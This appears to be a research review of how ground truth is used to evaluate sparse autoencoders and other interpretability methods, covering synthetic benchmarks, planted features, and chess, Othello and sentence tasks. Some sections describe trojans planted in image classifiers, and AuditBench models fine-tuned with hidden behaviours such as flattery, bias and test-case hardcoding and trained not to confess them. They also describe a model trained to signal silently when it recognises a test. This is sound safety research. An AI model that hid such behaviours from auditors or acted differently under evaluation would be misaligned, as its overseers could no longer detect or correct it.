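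These gains show how much faster researchers can work with a clear score and a short training run. They also show the risk of relying on one dataset. Chanin suspects that some of the improvement comes from overfitting to this set of synthetic features, and he had not been able to confirm the gains on language models. He planned to build a collection of synthetic models with different properties, which would make such overfitting harder.

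### Using known features to check other tests

Researchers can also use synthetic data to evaluate the proxy metrics they rely on when they have no list of true features. Most of these metrics come from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs trained on language models. Chanin rebuilt three of these metrics for SynthSAEBench and ran them on 35 trained SAEs and on his ideal SAE, whose latents are exact copies of true features and fire exactly when those features are active.

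Sparse probing, which measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect a property from a handful of latents, did fairly well. On tasks that combined a feature within the SAE's range with one outside it, the score from 16 latents had a rank correlation of 0.82 with MCC. But on the easiest tasks, which involved detecting a single common feature, the score could not separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones, because nearly every SAE scored above 99% even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

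Another metric, spurious correlation removal, did badly. It starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as being a doctor and being male, and measures how much of the confusion disappears when the researcher switches off the latents for the unwanted property. With the standard ten latents switched off, the ideal SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin switched off 500, the rank correlation between the metric's scores and MCC was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to get worse scores.

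Probably no one could have shown this on a language model, where there is no ideal SAE to try. But Chanin could not test some of the most widely used proxy metrics, which score written descriptions of latents, because invented directions have no meaning to describe.

### The lower-bound claim

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, meaning that a method has to pass it to be worth taking seriously. They don't argue that a good score proves that an SAE works on a language model.

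SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few feature directions. When an SAE does badly on a language model, one possible explanation is that the model's features may not be directions at all. SynthSAEBench rules out this explanation because it generates every activation as a sum of feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that if an SAE fails even there, we cannot expect it to succeed on a real model. None of the architectures they tested recovered the features perfectly, and they conclude that the SAEs and how people train them are at fault.

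The argument works only if the benchmark is no harder than a real model in other respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how many features a language model has, how much those features overlap, or how strongly they are correlated. They estimate that the features in SynthSAEBench overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and more than trillions would in a larger modern model. Every feature in the benchmark is a direction, which is the best case for an SAE, but if the estimate is right, those directions are unusually crowded. An SAE could therefore fail on the benchmark and still do well on a large model. Showing that failure on the benchmark carries over to real models requires evidence from real activations.

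The high scores from the automated search also weaken the conclusion about SAEs. Ordinary Matryoshka SAEs fell short on SynthSAEBench, but a modified version reached a firing F1 of 0.97, which Chanin had not thought possible for an SAE on this data. A failure on the benchmark may therefore show only that nobody has yet tuned that kind of SAE for it.

### Matches that never fire

Even with a complete list of features, researchers can count a feature as found when the SAE cannot detect it. Bal tested for this in the toy network with 22 features in 8 dimensions. For each feature, he took the latent whose direction was closest to the feature's and gave the network 500 inputs that contained only that feature. He recorded whether the latent fired and whether switching it off changed the network's output for that feature.

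In a well-trained TopK SAE, all 22 features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, so recall was 100%. But two of those latents never fired for their feature, even though their similarities were above 0.999. In a repeat of the experiment, Bal traced both cases to pairs of opposite features that shared one latent. One latent fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8, but it counted as a match for both because Bal ignored the sign of the similarity. If a feature counts as found only when its latent fires, recall falls from 100% to 91%.

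Retraining would not have fixed this, since a better SAE would match the shared line even more exactly. A researcher could still use the latent to add feature 8 to the network's output, but not to find out whether feature 8 was there. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, which it never takes in normal use, the output for feature 8 changed about 310 times as much as the average output for the other features.

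Bal's figure of 17 of 22 for a badly trained SAE is less convincing. His abstract calls these recovered features, but they are features whose closest latent never fired, however poor the match. Only about 11% of the features had matches above the 0.90 threshold in that SAE, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 as passing, with a similarity of 0.92. When he retrained the same kind of SAE with stricter controls on randomness, 18 features passed and 3 of their latents never fired. Because the number of matches rose so much, from two or three to 18, neither rate deserves much weight. The count for the well-trained SAE was 2 of 22 both times.

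He also tried the test on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts that he defined with example sentences. With a looser threshold of 0.5, seven concepts had a matching latent. One of the seven latents never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a rate.

SynthSAEBench would reveal a latent that never fires, because its firing recall would be zero. But the benchmark's random feature directions almost never form opposite pairs, since even the closest neighbours overlap by only about 0.15. Trained networks do form such pairs. Elhage and colleagues found that when each of five features was absent 80% of the time, their network stored the four most important as two opposite pairs. Even if the benchmark included such pairs, MCC would not penalise an SAE for getting the arrangement wrong, because MCC also ignores the sign.

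## The case for planting known features in a trained model

A random-number generator produces the activations in SynthSAEBench, and no network ever uses them. To test a method on a real network and still know one right answer, a researcher can plant a known feature in a trained model. The rest of the activations stay roughly as training left them, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how many features a network has or how much they overlap. The test also resembles searching a large model for a flaw that nobody has described in advance, which is what many people want these methods for.

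A researcher who plants a feature in a trained model knows the ground truth only for that feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives the example of a language model's activation at the word "Canada", which might be the sum of "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Planting a fifth feature would leave the other four as uncertain as before.

A researcher can plant a feature in the training data, in behaviour taught by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), in the weights, or directly in the activations.

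### Triggers in the training data

A trojan is a planted association between a trigger and a wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, as described in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada". Altering one training image in 3,000 was enough to plant the patch and style trojans.

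They then ran nine feature-synthesis methods, which construct images that push a network towards a chosen answer. For each trojan, 100 people per method looked at the method's ten best images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No method helped people identify the right trigger more than half the time overall, and none worked on the style triggers. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to the network's answer. These methods received images that already contained a trigger, but most still did little better than a simple edge detector, if at all. In 2020, Adebayo and others had similarly tested whether saliency methods help people identify simple bugs in models.

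Researchers can easily check whether a network has learned a trojan, which they can't do as easily for a property merely added to the training data. Casper and colleagues added the triggers to new images and found that the patch triggers worked 92% to 98% of the time and the object triggers only 31% to 43%.

The survey gave credit only for identifying the trigger. Suppose a method searches for whatever makes the network answer "cicada" and produces a picture of veined, transparent wings. The wings are very likely a real feature, since the network had learned to recognise cicadas long before anyone planted the fork. But "fork" is the only correct option, so the picture would count as a failure. Casper and colleagues saw something like this when they visualised internal neurons strongly linked to the target class. Those pictures did worse than pictures of the output neuron, partly, the researchers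 think, because they showed "distracting features" with little relevance to the trigger. Such features may be correct answers when the goal is to find the network's features rather than a trojan.

### Behaviour taught by fine-tuning

With language models, researchers more often plant a behaviour. In an auditing game that Samuel Marks and others ran in 2025, four teams examined a model without knowing that its makers had trained it to pursue a hidden objective, and three found the objective. Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces them with an AI agent, which investigates 56 models built for the purpose.

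The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gives 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

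The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the target model using one additional tool, then makes ten guesses. The run succeeds if any guess describes the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second AI model writes varied text openings, the target model continues each one, and the agent receives all the results.

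SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent succeeded on one version of these models in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it. Latents related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. The agent did better with three other tools, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with each.

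These figures don't measure the recall of the SAE's dictionary. The agent used a published SAE for the original Llama model, so the SAE had not been trained on the planted behaviours and could reveal them only through latents it already had. A failed run also doesn't show that the latents were uninformative. On a model that cheats at programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, the SAE tool returned latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't make the connection and asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

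If one of the ten guesses in a typical run is right, the scoring also ignores whether the other nine are inventions or real quirks of Llama, so the precision of the guesses could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. An agent that used all ten guesses on real but unplanted problems would fail. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove Llama's existing quirks, and that an agent may find one of these instead of the planted one, which complicates the rule for winning.

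In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) planted a label for a feature that the model already had. Language models can often recognise that they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it. To find out when, Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning testing in its written reasoning. The sign provides a label for each answer, which a researcher needs to measure firing precision.

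They used these labels to score ten linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), 22 readouts that translate activations into words, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None reliably predicted the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it.

The labels are uncertain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the fine-tuned model wrote the sign in 99.7% of its answers. On a set of scenarios that test whether an AI agent will act against its operators, it wrote the sign in 0.2%, and in 0.4% when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. The original Qwen model had mentioned suspecting a test in 13.5% of its reasoning on those scenarios. The fine-tuned model may no longer recognise them as tests, or it may recognise them but omit the sign. In the second case, a probe that correctly detected the recognition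 would be marked wrong.

### Weights built to carry out a known algorithm

In a trojaned network, the planted association is one of many that affect the output. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to build networks in which the planted mechanism is the only one. They started from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. A compiled transformer certainly runs the program, but it looks nothing like a trained one. Most of its weights are zero and it has no superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to compute their answers in the same way as the compiled ones:

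1. They run the new network on one input, but replace the activation of one component with the value it takes on a second input.
2. If that component corresponds to a step in the program, they make the same replacement in the program. Training rewards the network for giving the same output as the program.
3. If the component corresponds to nothing in the program, training penalises the network whenever the replacement makes its answer wrong.

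The third step was new. Networks trained without this step gave the right answers, and their planted components behaved correctly, but other components also affected the output. Adding the step gives the researchers a nearly complete list of the components that matter, so they can count false positives as well as misses.

This changed the result of comparing two circuit-discovery methods, ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, which search for the components and connections that a network uses for a task. An earlier study scored them mainly against circuits that people had worked out by hand, and found no significant difference. On 16 of the InterpBench models, ACDC was clearly better ($p \approx 0.0004$).

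Gupta and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve instead of precision, although they could calculate precision from the known circuits. The ROC curve compares the share of true connections that a method accepts with the share of false ones it accepts. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections and the true circuit uses 10. A method that accepts 9 of the 10 and only 5% of the other 990 has an excellent ROC score, but its precision is about 15%, because it has accepted about 50 false connections along with the 9 true ones.

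Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs. Each of their models does a single task and has too few features to need superposition, and the list covers whole components of the network rather than directions within them. The list may also have gaps, because some components outside the planted circuits affected the output when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of values from another input. However, many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it puts the network in a state it does not normally enter.

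### Directions added to the activations

The most direct way to test an SAE would be to add a known direction to a language model's activations. The researcher picks a direction $f$ and a small share of inputs, and on those inputs replaces the activation $x$ with $x + af$. She then trains an SAE on the resulting activations. She knows the direction, the strength $a$ and every input on which the feature is present, so for this one feature she can measure both how closely the SAE's learned direction matches $f$ and the firing precision. By repeating the test with weaker or rarer features, she could find where the SAE stops recovering them.

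She would also need to train a second SAE on the unaltered activations. If its dictionary contains a direction close to $f$, a match in the first SAE is not evidence that the method recovered the planted feature. She still couldn't tell from the comparison which of the other directions are real, since an SAE can produce the same artefacts with or without the planted feature.

Tests of this kind seem to be rare. Researchers who want known directions usually generate the whole activation, as in SynthSAEBench. They then have a complete list of the true features, but the activations don't come from a real network. Adding known directions to real activations would fix this, though the network's own features would still be unknown.

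### When the model relies on something else

Native features can also make a correct finding about the planted example count as an error. Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raised this problem for graph neural networks, which take graphs of linked nodes as input, such as the atoms of a molecule. An explanation method picks out the part of the graph that led to a prediction. To test one, researchers often plant a small pattern in a random graph, train a model to detect it, and check whether the explanation matches the pattern.

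A common choice is a "house" of five nodes, made of a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) points out that the house predicts the right label in nearly all cases, but so do the square alone and the triangle alone. Suppose the model looks only for the triangle. A method that correctly highlights the triangle's three nodes scores 60%, because the official answer has five. A method that highlights the whole house scores 100%, although two of its nodes had no effect on the prediction.

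The paper proposes searching for the smallest pattern that still predicts the label and using it as the ground truth. This would fix the example, but a model may use a larger pattern than it needs, or several patterns at once.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a poorly trained model may reach the right label without using the planted pattern, which makes that pattern the wrong standard for judging an explanation of the model. Some of the planted patterns are also so easy to recover that picking nodes or links at random finds them, so a high score isn't informative. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark for graph explanation methods, also warns that it is not always clear whether a model used the planted pattern.

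Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing the model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues inserted their triggers into new images, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues removed parts of a picture. A trigger that changes the output influences the model, but the model may be responding to only part of it. One of Casper's triggers was a green star, and researchers can't tell from a 98% success rate whether the network had learned the colour, the shape or both.

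### Whether planting changes the model

The case for planting known features assumes that the altered model is still a fair example of a trained model. Some evidence supports this assumption. After Casper and colleagues planted all twelve trojans, their network lost only 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. Sheshadri and colleagues left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones.

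A small planted change can be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning alters a small and readable part of a model's representations, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems arose in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues have a similar worry about trojans, since planting one tends to create a very strong link between trigger and response.

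AuditBench plants each behaviour in models trained in different ways, which shows how much the planting method matters. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it. The success rate fell to 22.2% with the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training. The best tool overall reached 86.6% on the easiest models, but no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest. A researcher who had built only one kind of model could have concluded that the best tool was excellent or that it was nearly useless. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind most resembles a future model with a real hidden problem, and they recommend testing on many kinds.

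Planting can also put particular methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside, were very small. They suspect that training the networks until they passed every replacement test caused this, and that it could explain why some gradient-based methods did poorly. This weakens their argument that a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large ones, because a gradient-based method might fail on InterpBench but work on a network trained in the usual way.

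### When recall is enough

Defenders of planting can reply that recall is sometimes enough. An auditor looking for a hidden objective can tolerate false leads if she can check each one quickly. The agent that found the bias against AI regulation treated the SAE's latents as suggestions and confirmed the bias by questioning the model, so its finding didn't depend on whether the rest of the SAE's dictionary matched real features.

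An auditor needs to know a method's recall before concluding that a model has no hidden objective. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a hidden objective had there been one, and planting objectives is one of the few ways to estimate that probability. Planted objectives are probably easier to find than natural ones, so the estimate is likely to be too high. If a method misses most of the planted objectives, there is therefore little reason to trust it when it finds nothing.

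False leads can still hurt an agent's performance, and AuditBench measures some of this effect. One tool adds a direction to the model's activations that is meant to make it more honest. The altered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, the agent pursued them, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Another tool supplied transcripts from an automated audit. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. They found the planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for agents with ordinary chat alone. So a tool with many false findings can score lower even when the benchmark counts only the planted behaviour. But the drop depends on how well the agent handles false leads, so it can't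 be converted into an estimate of precision.

The defence doesn't cover researchers who want to use the dictionary itself as a description of the model. If a researcher switches off a latent to remove a capability, or reports that a model represents a certain concept, her claim is about a direction she did not plant, and her recall on planted directions is not direct evidence for it.

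## The case for tasks whose properties are known in advance

To predict legal moves in a chess game, a language model has to keep track of where the pieces are. It learns to represent facts such as "there is a knight on f3" in ordinary training, and a chess program can label every position in every game. Researchers who favour this approach want features that they did not plant but can still name and check. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, object that toy models may lack crucial aspects of real language models, and think injecting known features into a real model is open to similar objections.

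### Chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two small language models with the same architecture. One was trained on 16 million human chess games, and the other on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. The models received only lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", with no picture of the board. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

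Linear probes trained on activations labelled with the correct position recover almost the whole board in both games, which is more direct evidence that the models represent it. The Othello model also seems to have only one linear representation of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a probe identified the state of a square with 99.4% accuracy. Removing the directions it relied on and retraining it reduced accuracy to 33%, which is chance for three options. An SAE that misses those directions therefore can't find a second linear copy in the same activations.

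Karvonen and colleagues' main list for chess has 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. Their list for Othello has 128. They also listed strategic properties for chess, such as whether a piece is pinned or the player can still castle.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

They scored SAEs in two ways. Coverage takes each property $g$ on the list $G$, finds the latent that detects it best, and averages the results:

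$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(i, g).$$

$F_1(i,g)$ combines the firing precision and firing recall of latent $i$ as a detector of $g$. A latent counts as "on" when it exceeds some fraction of its maximum value. The researchers try ten fractions and keep the best.

Board reconstruction lets many latents work together:

1. On 1,000 training games, the researchers label each latent with every property for which its firing precision is at least 0.95.
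2. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property holds whenever a latent with that label fires.
3. They compare the predicted board with the real one and average the F1 scores over all positions.

These were the best scores for pieces on squares:

| | Linear probe | SAE, trained model | SAE, randomly initialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
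| Othello coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents detect combinations. A latent for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" is right about both pieces whenever it fires, so it helps to rebuild the board. But it misses every position that has only one of the two, so its F1 for each piece is low. So the SAEs learned a lot about the board without having a separate latent for each property on the list.

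The probes help show whether information the SAE missed was present in the model, so a researcher can often distinguish a failure of the SAE from a property the model never learned. This is harder with a phrase planted in the training data. The probe scores 0.98 for pieces on squares, so the shortfall there comes from the SAE. For forks and pins, the probe reaches only 0.68 and 0.67, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent these linearly. It would therefore be unfair to blame an SAE for its low coverage of them (0.38 and 0.33).

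The scores also reveal differences that older metrics don't. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good by L0 and by how well the model performed on their reconstructions, but the larger ones did better on both board scores. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight SAE architectures on the Othello model at roughly equal L0 and reported reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94.

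The absolute scores may be misleading. An appendix to Karvonen and colleagues' paper gives lower chess scores for the same class of properties, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. Cao and colleagues found that the evaluation software doesn't score blank squares in Othello but still counts them in the number of properties it divides by, so coverage can't exceed 0.667. If the published 0.52 has the same ceiling, the average over the scored properties is about 0.78, and the SAE trails the probe by less than half as much as it appears to.

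### Properties that are too easy to predict

Some properties hold so often, or follow so closely from the move number, that a latent can predict them without representing the board. Early in a game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a latent that only detects the third move would have high firing precision for "white king on e1".

Karvonen and colleagues therefore exclude pieces on their starting squares from the score. To see how much this matters, they trained an SAE on the first layer of the chess model, which contains very little information about the board. The SAE scored 0.01 on reconstruction with the starting squares masked and 0.52 with them included. Without this control, a researcher could have reported that an SAE had recovered half the board from activations that barely represent it.

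The randomly initialised model provides a second check by exposing weak items on the list of strategic properties. For "the player to move has a queen", an SAE on the random model scored 0.95 on reconstruction, and an SAE on the trained model scored 0.97. For "the player to move is in check", the scores were 0.00 and 1.00. Only the second result is evidence that the SAE found something the model had learned. Coverage is also somewhat inflated by design because it is calculated from the best of thousands of latents for each property, which probably explains part of the 0.27 for the random Othello model.

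### Reference dictionaries for a sentence task

Researchers have no list of the properties a model must track in ordinary language, but they can come close to writing one for some narrow tasks. Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small usually completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model detects the repeated name and its position, then copies the other name. This suggests that the model tracks three properties: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of them comes first.

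Makelov and colleagues computed a direction for each value of each property by averaging. The direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{indirect object is Mary}) - \text{mean}(x),$$

and they approximate any activation as the overall mean plus three such directions. The result is a supervised dictionary, which serves as a reference for SAEs. They tested the reference before relying on it. To change Mary to Anna inside the model, for example, they would subtract $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and add $u_{\text{Anna}}$. Across the properties and parts of the network they tested, such edits gave the same prediction as swapping in the activations from a sentence with the new value more than 80% of the time.

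They then asked how many SAE latents they had to change to make the same edits. For each sentence, an algorithm chose the latents without regard to their meaning, so an SAE could succeed even if its features differed from the reference. With SAEs trained on sentences from the task, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. SAEs trained on general web text often required editing 32 or more.

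As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same task sentences but froze the dictionary at its random starting directions. These did much worse than the ordinary task-trained SAEs, so learning the directions had helped. (On several proxy metrics, by contrast, SAEs with frozen parts score nearly as well as fully trained ones.) But the frozen SAEs did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text, which is a poor result for the kind of SAE that researchers normally use, even though the frozen SAEs had the advantage of training on the task.

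The reference also revealed missing features that would be hard to notice without a list of what to expect. In one attention head, the subject's name and the indirect object's name affected the output by a similar amount, yet the SAEs found latents for many indirect objects and very few subjects, whatever the training settings. The directions for indirect objects were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs found more of the subjects.

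Newer SAEs do better on this task. In the later conference version, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) report that Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and TopK SAEs are competitive with the supervised dictionary. This may not carry over to other tasks. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, tested whether methods could isolate variables that a model is known to need for a task. A supervised method did best, and SAE latents were no better than the model's raw neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the MIB benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that used non-linear functions.

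All of this requires someone to have worked out the task first. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out that needing so much prior knowledge limits which models and tasks researchers can use. They offer a way to find the relevant activations automatically and compute reference features there. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) instead takes its list of concepts from grammar. Each concept is a word in a certain role, such as "actor" as the subject. As one would expect, TopK SAEs matched these concepts less well than SAEs trained with the labels.

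### Formal languages

A researcher can also write the grammar herself. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic with the operator written first, and a fragment of English with ten words for each part of speech. More than 99% of the strings the models generated were valid.

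In the arithmetic language, one known variable is the number of expressions a program still needs to read to complete the current one. The count starts at 1, a two-part operator raises it by one, and a digit lowers it by one. For "+ × 2 3 4" it goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the expression is complete at zero. Menon and colleagues found a latent that fires when the count is exactly 1, with a correlation of 0.97. Other latents tracked adverbs (0.999), adjectives (0.985) and bracket depth (0.92). These correlations show that such latents exist, but they don't measure recall, because the researchers found the latents by inspecting SAEs they had already selected for good reconstruction.

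When Menon and colleagues forced the counting latent to its maximum, to zero or to minus its maximum, the model wrote exactly as many expressions as before. Forcing the adjective latent changed neither the mix of words nor the grammar. So even a latent's near-perfect correlation with a variable the task requires doesn't show that the model computes with that latent. Adding a term that rewards causal influence to the training loss produced latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as expected, but produced none for the other two languages.

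The results were also sensitive to the SAE's setup. On the arithmetic language, the model's output was valid 99.9% of the time when TopK reconstructions replaced its activations, but 0% of the time when the researchers normalised the SAE's inputs and outputs. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) repeated the English test with more SAE types, and in all but one of them, some latents fired together across different parts of speech.

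### Latents that match nothing on the list

A chess program can label every listed property, so firing precision is easy to measure in chess. Dictionary precision still depends on the latents that match no listed property.

Karvonen and colleagues' larger chess SAEs had 8,192 latents for 768 piece-on-square properties. Even if one latent matched each property perfectly, 7,424 latents would be left over, and precision could be anywhere from 9% to 100%, depending on how many of them represent real features that aren't on the list. For an Othello SAE of the same size, with 128 properties, the lower bound is below 2%.

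Some of the leftover latents probably track real properties. Karvonen and colleagues found many that track surface details such as particular tokens, and one that fires for a knight on e2 or e7, depending on whose turn it is. Cao and colleagues showed that the Othello model's activations also contain information about whether the latest move was legal. One linear classifier could detect this with 89% accuracy, and another could distinguish between kinds of violation somewhat less successfully. A latent that tracked illegal moves would be a discovery, but it would match nothing on the Othello list, which includes only pieces on squares.

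A latent can also pass the 0.95 rule without representing a listed property. For example, a latent that fires only in one common opening would pass for nearly every piece that has moved in that opening, even though it represents the opening and not the individual pieces.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list depends on their own knowledge of chess and may leave out relevant features. Other researchers have started to use such lists to decide when to stop training. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained an SAE on the chess model Maia-2 and kept the version that best matched 93 properties of the board. This favours SAEs that find those 93 properties but does not check most of the 16,384 latents.

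Making the list longer helps only up to a point. Makelov and colleagues note that the property "inputs on which this latent fires" describes any latent perfectly, so a useful description also has to be simple, and simplicity is hard to define. They allowed descriptions such as "the subject is one of these ten names", and up to 30 names for SAEs trained on web text. A stricter limit would reject some real features, and a looser one would accept more artefacts. They also found that more than one list can fit the same task. Separate directions for name and position gave almost the same reconstructions as directions for each name in each position, although a third list, based on the first, second and third names in the sentence, fitted poorly. Testing lists against the model's activations can therefore rule out bad ones but may leave several good ones, and a latent that matches a feature on one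 list may match nothing on another.

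## The case for negative controls when no feature is known

Researchers have no list of known properties for ordinary language, so they rely on proxy metrics, such as how well a written description predicts when a latent fires. A negative control tests such a metric by removing something that training produced, repeating the procedure, and checking whether the score falls. If random weights or random directions score about as well as the learned ones, a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. This check needs no list of true features, so researchers can run it on any model for which they can train an SAE.

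Adebayo and others found in 2018 that saliency methods can produce plausible pictures even when the network's weights are random. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, that some of the structure researchers find in a network comes from its input data and some comes from the researchers' own minds.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) picked 25 neurons at random from the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model, and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most. They did the same for 33 random directions, and drew 29 more sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing which kind it was. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the sets of random sentences.

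BERT's neurons look meaningful when their top sentences are compared with random sentences, but they look no more meaningful than random directions in the activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The patterns also changed with the source of the text. The top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs when they came from Quora, began with dates when they came from Wikipedia, and described people taking things out of pockets and bags when they came from novels.

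The choice of control determines how much a test result is worth. Suppose that a share $t$ of real features and a share $c$ of false directions would pass a test. Then

$$\text{odds that a direction is real after it passes} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{t}{c}.$$

If false directions behave like random ones, $c$ is 0.82 for Bolukbasi and colleagues' test. Seeing a pattern then multiplies the odds by at most 1.22, which would raise a 50% chance to 55%. A researcher who had compared the neurons only with random sentences would have set $c$ to 0.14 and thought the factor could be as high as 7.

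### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions:

- In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals.
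- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token (a word or word fragment) at the input.
- They also used the models as they were before any training.
- As a stricter control, they kept the trained weights but fed the model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

For each SAE, a larger language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones where the latent had fired. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise-fed model scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did relatively worse. An earlier study of a one-layer transformer had also found that such scores distinguished trained models from random ones.

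The latents themselves differed more than their scores. Those from random models mostly fired on one token or a handful of tokens, which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If $q_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t,$$

which is zero for a latent that fires on only one token. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it was usually lower and did not rise. Entropy therefore detected a difference that the description scores missed, although it can't identify false latents, since a trained model may well have a real feature for a single word.

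It is also unclear whether the latents from random models are false. If the input to a layer is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_j a_j \,(W f_j),$$

which is again a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. A random layer can thus pass on the sparse structure of language, and an SAE may recover it correctly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their result shows that a good description score can't distinguish what a model learned from what it inherited from its input. It doesn't show how many latents of a trained model are spurious.

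SAEs trained on random models do much worse on some other tests. In the chess experiments, they could rebuild almost none of the board. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because individual concepts are rare and correspond to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) later added a comparison on Pythia-1B, in which SAEs for the trained model generally scored significantly higher than those for the random one.

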